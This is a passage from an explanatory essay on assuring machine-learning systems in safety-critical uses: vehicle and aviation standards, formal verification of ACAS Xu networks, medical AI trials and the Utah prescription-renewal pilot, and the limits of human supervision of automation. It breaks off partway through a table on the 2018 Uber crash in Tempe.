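The shuttle's first claim depends on a learned component, and 3,000 staged approaches are thin evidence by themselves. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for building up the rest, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), usually known as AMLAS. It has six stages, shown here with the shuttle:

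1. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what the learned component must contribute. The shuttle's detector has to report a pedestrian in its path by the time she is 20 metres away.
2. They turn this into requirements they can measure. Some concern performance, such as the share of pedestrians missed and the error in their position. Others concern robustness, such as low sun, rain, or a person crouching.
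3. They specify the data and justify them as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures from the height of a lorry's cab would be a poor match for the shuttle's camera. The team sets aside some data that the people training the model never see.
4. They train the model, recording why they chose its design and settings, and test it as they go.
5. People independent of the training team verify the model on the data set aside, along with any formal proofs that are possible.
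6. They install the model in the shuttle, test the two together, and arrange for the shuttle to detect and tolerate the model's mistakes.

At each stage the team also writes the matching part of the safety case. The data serve much of the purpose that detailed requirements serve in DO-178C. An auditor has no rule about wheelchairs to read, but can at least count the wheelchairs in the training pictures, provided someone has listed them as something to count. Chen and colleagues add that AMLAS requires new and costly kinds of evidence, relies on manual work, and concentrates on development, so it deals poorly with systems that continue to learn in use.

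### Standards for road vehicles

The detector that misses a wheelchair also exposed a gap in the car industry's standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, but this detector is doing what its training made it do. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

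ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers deal with known hazards by redesigning the car or restricting its use, and they test for unknown ones until they have grounds to think few remain. A closed freeway lane was a known hazard for Waymo by April 2026, while a mattress on the road may stay unknown until a car encounters one.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds a process for AI components. Chen and colleagues list its main elements, including safety goals specific to the AI's behaviour, checks on the quality and coverage of the data, and monitoring on the road. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, takes the safety-case approach and contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that developers must address or explain why they don't apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service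 that would reveal a false assumption. If the shuttle's safety case assumes that people step out in front of it once a day, but they do so every ten minutes, its makers have to revise the case.

None of these standards sets a pass mark for cars. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, also doubt that standards alone can justify an end-to-end system. In such a system, learned software turns camera images into driving decisions, with no separate detector to examine. There are no validated standards for these systems yet.

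### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

For some small networks, mathematicians can prove facts about behaviour that no amount of testing could establish. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its decisions in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

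Each network has 300 units that output their input when it is positive and zero when it isn't. If engineers knew which units were on, the network would reduce to simple linear equations, but there are 2^300 possible combinations, or about 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that delays the choice for each unit until it is needed, and so avoids checking almost all of the combinations. Given a range of inputs and a rule, the program can prove that no input in the range breaks the rule, or find one that does, though it sometimes runs out of time.

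One rule prohibited a network from advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks they checked against this rule obeyed it. They also found an input that made one network break a different rule, about when it may change an earlier advisory to turn left.

The first proof covers infinitely many situations, but in all of them the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they meet, or one passes above the other, in less than a second. The proof also rules out only one bad answer, so it does not guarantee a good one.

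Whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on a sequence of advisories and turns. Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed such sequences in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. These were prototype networks and no aircraft was in danger, but the system could fail to prevent a collision even though the proofs about single advisories were correct.

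Tan (2026) writes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a proof is only as good as the rule it checks, a general problem that Parnas had raised about missile defence. For ACAS Xu, engineers could at least write rules, because distance and speed have clear meanings. With a camera, they can prove that small changes to the pixels of one picture won't change the answer, but they can't write a rule for when the answer is right, because they have no formula for "pedestrian".

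### A simple part that can overrule the learned one

The shuttle's emergency brake shows another way out, which is to rely less on the network. The brake ignores the detector and uses a laser sensor to measure the distance to anything in the shuttle's path. If the shuttle is moving at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, with half a second to react and gentle braking of 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is about 9 metres. The brake comes on whenever something is closer than that plus a margin. Programmers can write this rule in a few lines and follow the whole DO-178C process, from requirement to code to test.

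Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the brake has any fault. The chance that both fail for a given pedestrian is then at most one in 100,000. Multiplying the two probabilities is usually unsafe, because two systems tend to fail on the same hard cases. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed that it can be sound when the second number is the chance that the simple system has any fault, since a system without faults handles the hard cases too. If ten pedestrians an hour cross the shuttle's path, the brake reduces dangerous failures from one in 100 hours to one in 10,000, which is a large gain but still far from one in a billion.

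In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of a critical component before relying on it, and that this is infeasible for a learned one. So they would minimize the trust placed in the network and surround it with simpler guards, an approach they contrast with trying to make the network itself trustworthy. They accept that many systems need both, because a guard often needs machine learning of its own to perceive its surroundings.

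*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes several robots with monitors. In one simulated warehouse, a monitor checked that an overhead robot kept its distance from a human worker. For a robot arm that catches space debris, engineers wrote 20 requirements and deliberately introduced faults, which the monitors could detect. Tests on real hardware also exposed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

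A guard of this kind protects only against dangers it can measure. The shuttle's brake would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes, because the road between the cones was clear. A guard against that mistake would have to recognize the cones, which probably takes another learned component. Braking can also be the wrong response, as it is when a car stops on a railway crossing. The laser may react to a plastic bag or a cloud of steam, and a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it.

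### Aviation rules at the end of 2026

Aviation regulators have so far kept learned systems out of functions whose failure alone could kill people. The draft joint standard from SAE International (ARP6983) and its European counterpart EUROCAE (ED-324) applies only up to Level C, and only to networks that engineers train on labelled data and freeze before use. A flight-control program at Level A is outside its scope, however well it performs.

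By August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on the draft and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. That date has passed, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of its AI working group, still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A second edition is to cover further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

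EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the human user. Level 0 AI processes information without affecting decisions, Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI automatically makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. The levels don't measure how severe a failure would be, so a Level 1 system can still do harm if a pilot acts on its bad advice.

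EASA's NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, proposes general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA has deliberately limited how critical these systems can be at first and ruled out learning in service. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June goes further and explores Level 3, including operations with nobody present, but it is not a rule.

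The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes AI that stops learning before use from AI that keeps changing. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to critical ones. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who build and use it.

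Daedalean, a Swiss company, has been the test case. Its software uses cameras and a neural network to help pilots of small aircraft spot other traffic, and the company is seeking approval at Level C. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported an expected approval date of early 2025. By June 2025, the company had completed two of four audits, and the expected date had moved to the end of the year (AIN, 2025).

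The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read strictly, that would rule out most deep neural networks, even those that only help a pilot look for other aircraft.

### Whether process evidence is worth the trouble

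Many developers of learned systems put more weight on data and simulation. Scanlon and colleagues (2022), who work for Waymo, reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation, with the company's software replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. By their account, the software would have prevented 75% of the crashes, against 62.5% for a model of a human driver who is always sober and attentive. A result like this bears directly on whether people live or die, whereas a complete set of traced requirements does so only if the requirements were right. Leveson herself attributes nearly all software accidents to flawed requirements.

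That is a serious objection to applying DO-178C to a neural network unchanged. The aviation committee seems to accept part of it, since its draft takes what it calls a performance-based approach and treats a learned component as safe when its performance is above set thresholds. The objection is weaker against safety cases, which can include any amount of performance data. Waymo also writes safety cases, and *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes its method.

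The remaining disagreement is mostly about who must see the evidence and when. The National Academies observe that in the United States, the FAA usually joins a project early in development, while NHTSA tends to become involved near the end. Their committee wants makers to show that a learned system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. It also proposes outside review of deployment plans, modelled on the boards that approve experiments on human subjects.

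Developers can reply that such reviews take time, and that more people will die during the delay if the cars are already safer than human drivers. The length of the delay depends on what the reviewers ask for. Before Waymo's cars carried passengers on freeways, a regulator could have asked how often they recognized a closed lane, and asked again before they returned to freeways with new software in June 2026. Waymo could have answered by staging closures on a test track, which would have taken far fewer miles of driving than measuring a death rate and would not have required anyone to interpret the network's internal workings.

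## Whether a medical AI must be understood or only tested

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people with bipolar disorder. If doctors accept treatments they can't explain, they could perhaps accept a neural network's diagnosis on the same terms. People who reject the comparison think a doctor should be able to check how a machine reached its answer before acting on it.

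### The case for testing alone

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters most about a medical decision is whether it helps the patient.
2. A careful trial can show that a treatment helps without showing why.
3. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a good explanation is no substitute for a trial.
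4. Researchers can measure a diagnostic program's accuracy without knowing how it works.

So doctors may rely on an accurate program that nobody can explain, and insisting on a less accurate one because it is easier to explain could harm patients.

The heart drug flecainide shows how badly a theory can mislead. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and flecainide suppresses them, so in the 1980s cardiologists prescribed it to prevent deaths. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported a trial that compared flecainide and a similar drug with a placebo in heart attack survivors. Although the drugs suppressed the extra beats, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

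London argues that regulators should ask for good evidence that a program is accurate at a particular task in particular patients, and should restrict the program to that use. The comparison with drugs is the weak point of this argument, because a pill is chemically the same in every hospital, while a program's accuracy can change with a new camera, different patients or a software update. This restriction helps only if somebody notices that the use has changed.

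### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, distinguishes between a model that people can read and a black box that comes with a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues for the readable kind:

1. When a mistake can do serious harm, people need to be able to check the reasoning behind a decision.
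2. A separate explanation can't match the black box in every case. If it did, it could replace the black box.
3. Where the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, a readable model is usually about as accurate.
4. So using a black box there gives up the ability to check and gains little or nothing.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) contains the best example for her side. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them, so sending them home could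 have killed them. The researchers decided against the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they had no way to find all the other patterns like it. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes, and in which a doctor could see the asthma rule and remove it.

The example also shows that the kind of test matters. Testing the neural network on more hospital records would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients in those records did die less often. A trial in which the network's advice changed where patients were treated could have exposed it, but would have endangered some of them.

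Rudin's third premise holds best for tables of measurements. It is weaker for photographs and scans, where the raw data are millions of pixels, although her group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples. She suggests that regulators forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A milder version would require any company selling a black box to report the accuracy of the best readable alternative.

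### Explanations that reassure too much

As a compromise, many companies attach an explanation to a black box. For an X-ray, this is often a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that such explanations can't justify relying on any individual diagnosis. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the network responded to signs of pneumonia there or to something irrelevant, such as the way the machine took the picture. Doctors tend to assume that the network responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves.

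Other research supports their worry. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained numbers in image networks with random ones, which destroyed everything the networks had learned, yet some heat-map methods still produced much the same pictures. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had more information to take in. That result also counts against Rudin, since the visible model was simple. Being able to read a model helps an expert checking for faults before release more than it helps a busy person using it.

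Ghassemi and colleagues would have regulators use explanations to find faults, but base approval on tests with new patients at other hospitals. In practice, this is close to London's position. Rudin agrees that explanations attached to a black box are unreliable, but concludes that hospitals should avoid black boxes.

### Two systems that went through trials

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the result. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Abràmoff, who founded the company that made it, and colleagues (2018) tested it on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Staff there took the photographs, and a specialist reading centre judged the same eyes from wider photographs and a retinal scan, neither of which the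 software received.

Among 819 people with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. If a tenth of the people screened have more than mild disease, about 1.5% of the people it clears will have it, as will only about half of the people it refers.

The trial did not measure whether patients kept their sight. This matters less because earlier trials had shown that treating the disease prevents blindness, so finding more cases should help. But patients have to be examined first. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group was examined, compared with 22% of those referred.

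The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening came closer to measuring what happens to patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

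Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results in The Lancet after two years of follow-up. They counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
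| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, a difference of 11 cases. Chance alone could explain this, since two counts of this size typically differ by about 13. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did.

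AI screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the other 65 were presumably growing slowly enough to surface at a later screening, or never. Early detection may save lives when a cancer would have surfaced later, but otherwise it exposes women to treatment they don't need. Longer follow-up could show how many cancers were of each kind. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if software cleared scans alone. It is good evidence for using the software the way these clinics did, and nobody had to explain the risk scores to obtain it.

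### A sepsis alarm that failed in use

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

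*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert setting within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics.

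Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Tuning changes how many alerts a hospital receives, but not the AUC, which covers every possible setting.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) later studied what went wrong with the model. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for sepsis. Much of the model's apparent skill probably came from data that reflected the doctors' own suspicions.

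The sepsis model doesn't clearly support either side of the explanation debate. It was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and is one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret. But Epic kept the details private, so outside doctors couldn't check for inputs that revealed the answer. Publishing the details might have exposed the fault earlier, as Rudin would expect. Ghassemi and colleagues would point out that a test at one new hospital exposed the fault without those details. It would have been better to do either before hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

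### Patients who ask a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group, which used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the descriptions directly, the chatbots' models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

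People left out important details, and they often failed to pick the right suggestion when the chatbot gave several. Two people described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar words, but chatbots told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted these failures. The models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a high exam score wouldn't show that they are.

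Draelos and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to grade four chatbots' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January, on written cases. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, though it did well on textbook ones such as strokes. Unlike Bean's study, neither of these involved patients, so they measure the quality of the advice and not what people do with it.

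### What Utah lets software renew

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic, which makes the system, also runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The state agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice, under the terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

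The system may renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances and injections. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the system checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it proposes a renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

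Physicians check less as the pilot grows:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 1,000. If each of the first 250 patients asks for one renewal, there is a 78% chance that the physicians will see no such mistake in phase one. Phase two would probably reveal at least one, but only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

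Doctronic promises to log every step so that others can trace the system's clinical reasoning. Such a log would show an investigator which questions the system asked and which it left out. But the system's own account of its reasons, like a heat map, may not show what determined its decision.

The company supported its application with a study by its own staff. The study compared the system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits and found that their treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2% of cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But the system's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so at least 91 patients must have received different diagnoses with plans that the study counted as aligned. That can be reasonable when two illnesses need the same rest and fluids, but it makes 99.2% a loose measure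 of agreement. The visits were also for urgent care, where a patient has a new complaint, which is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

### The medical board's objections

Physicians objected from the start. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It argued that every renewal is a clinical decision in which a doctor may have to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. Without that check, it said, patients who keep renewing can stay on unsuitable drugs for years.

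The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that a physician still approved every renewal. They said the system would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. That answers the board's worry about phase one, but the pilot is meant to find out whether physicians can stop checking each renewal.

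The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller reply on 6 May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office conceded that Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, while a full medical record may also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's decision to stop the drug. It pointed out that ordinary practice often doesn't use the full record either. Utah's pharmacists may give emergency refills from a pharmacy's own files, and busy clinics approve renewals in batches with little review. But it admitted that a pharmacist meets the patient in person, and that missing test results matter most in long-term illness.

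A pharmacist can, for example, measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system can't (Drug Topics, 2026).

The office decided to encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video visit, partly because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes that patients taking some blood thinners or the water pill chlorthalidone have recent test results on file. It also calls for removing flecainide from the list and directs Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denies liability for malpractice.

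### What 91% agreement measures

That month the state published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system proposed a renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the system proposed a renewal that the physician was not ready to approve. The physicians considered 69% of the system's referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

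Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small number of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician examined the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and that at least one of the two approved 97% of proposed renewals. Because the second physician saw only those cases, the second review could only raise the approval rate. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, offers a more useful comparison, stating that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. If so, much of the 9% may be ordinary variation between doctors.

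Even perfect agreement would not show that patients are safe, because the reviewers judged each case from the information the system had gathered. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 have developed kidney trouble that makes their usual dose dangerous, and don't know it. The system has no record of it, so neither does the physician. Both approve all 1,000 renewals, and 20 people receive a dangerous dose. The eye trial avoided this problem because the reading centre had better images than the software and could find disease the software had missed.

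Doctors can also share a mistaken belief. In the 1980s, a program that renewed flecainide for heart attack survivors would have scored well because many cardiologists would have agreed with it, even as its patients died. Doctors now use the drug more selectively, but the state put it on Doctronic's list and removed it only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards objected.

Measuring how often the AI agrees with doctors can miss benefits as well as harms. The memorandum cites an estimate that failing to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of this failure comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. A patient who renews a prescription in minutes instead of running out may avoid a stroke, even if a cautious doctor would have wanted another test first. Nobody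 has shown that the pilot prevents strokes in this way.

A randomized trial could measure both. Half of the volunteers would renew their prescriptions through the system without a doctor's approval and half in the usual way, and researchers would compare missed doses, blood pressure and hospital admissions. If 1% of patients a year normally go to hospital because of their medicines, a trial with about 2,300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. This is a modest study compared with the hundreds of millions of miles of driving needed to measure road deaths, although rarer harms would need a larger one.

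Most of the pilot's benchmarks measure agreement, completed renewals, speed and patient satisfaction. The regulatory agreement also calls for a yearly review of clinical outcomes and requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, but a patient who has a stroke may never tell the company that renewed her prescription. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no known serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had left most outcome measures to later phases. The May memorandum acknowledges that the safety and effectiveness of such renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because the patients who choose the service may not be typical.

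### The pilot in late 2026

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. The state had begun an independent review of the data and set up a working group with the medical board. Fierce Healthcare described a second phase in which Doctronic would check only 10% of cases, a much lighter review than the agreement requires. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a doctor approving every renewal. By then the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). So Utah's results come from software that proposes renewals to a doctor rather than prescribing alone.

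The state has also gone beyond renewals. On 5 October the company Nolla Health began offering first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, based on the patient's medical history and a scan of her face. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and those for the next 400 in weekly checks afterwards, then at least 10% each month. The likely side effects are redness and peeling, so mistakes should do much less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The state has also approved another company's plan to use AI for refills in long-term illness, and it was asking the board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

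Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who is also on the state's advisory group, had warned of such expansion in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports her concern that once people have accepted a system, a company can change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at first. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman calls the state's approach flawed and wants common standards for deciding when such a system is ready to practise, much as doctors need a licence. Utah is considering something similar, with FDA-evaluated training followed by a monitored "digital residency".

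### The FDA and bills in Congress

The FDA has stayed out of the Utah pilot. In January it took no position and said the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)). Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state or later decide that such software needs FDA authorization.

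FDA authorization often involves less evidence than the eye trial provided. IDx-DR had no predecessor, so its makers had to use a route for new kinds of device. More than nine in ten authorized AI devices have instead used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 903 AI devices and found that only 505 reported a clinical performance study, and that 12 of those studies were randomized trials. Equivalence can be enough for a small change to a scanner, but it is weaker evidence for a learned system because two networks that do the same job can fail on different patients.

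American law also gives companies a reason to offer explanations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from FDA device rules if it advises health professionals and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images. Rudin could support such a rule if the basis they reviewed were the model itself. Ghassemi and colleagues give a reason to worry about the rule, because a convincing but unreliable explanation could help a product avoid the testing that would expose its faults.

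The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would change federal law to let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorized it. The 2023 bill died in committee. Utah's waiver meets only the state condition, so under the bill Doctronic would also need FDA authorization, which Utah does not require. But 510(k) clearance would be enough, and once one AI prescriber was on the market, its competitors might only have to show that they were similar to it.

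## Whether a human supervisor makes an AI system safe

People who doubt a machine will often accept it if a person is in charge of it. In Utah a physician still approves each prescription renewal, robotaxi companies put specialists behind the wheel when they test on freeways, and armies promise to keep human judgment over weapons. The compromise is attractive because people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so a person might catch the machine's.

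A supervisor prevents an accident only if she notices the error, understands it well enough to choose the right response, has the time and authority to act, and still has the skill to carry out the response. If each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, she stops about two-thirds of the errors (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

A human supervisor may also catch a smaller share of a machine's mistakes as the machine improves. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake an hour and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100 hours. Engineers then make the car three times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90%. Now a mistake gets through every 30 hours, more than three times as often as before. If the engineers improve the car until it makes one mistake in 1,000 hours, even a driver who catches only half of them lets one through every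 2,000 hours. The danger is greatest in between, when the car is reliable enough that people stop watching it but still makes frequent mistakes.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in chemical plants and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easy parts of a job because they think operators are unreliable, then leave the operators the hard parts, which the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

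An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual, but skill fades without practice. She also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing, and in an emergency she may have only a few seconds to form one. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge also doubted that people could watch for rare faults. Citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, she wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. That is probably too strong. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, a serious decline,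 but they still caught most of the jumps. However, the pointer made a dozen double jumps every half-hour, while a supervisor may wait months for a good machine to make an error.

An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead of a person, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits her with predicting problems that later led to accidents.

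### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat alone in the car to take over if needed. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

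| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
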